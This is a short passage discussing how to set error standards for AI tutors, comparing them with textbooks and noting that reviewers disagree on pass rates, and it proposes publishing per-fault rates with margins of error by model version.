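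The comparison with textbooks is limited because a publisher can correct a mistake for every class once one teacher finds it, while a mistake in a private conversation usually has only one reader. A strict limit is therefore fair for solutions that a developer prepares in advance, since an expert can check each one once and thousands of students benefit. For live conversation, it is more useful to compare the AI tutor with what the student would otherwise have, which may be a good human tutor, a search engine or no help.

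A tutor near any pass mark could also pass or fail depending on who reviews it, since one careful reviewer can pass 22 of 30 dialogues and another only 15 of the same 30. Publishing the measured rate for each kind of fault, with its margin of error and the model version, would partly avoid this problem. A school teaching fractions to beginners could then demand a lower fault rate than a university whose students are revising for an exam.
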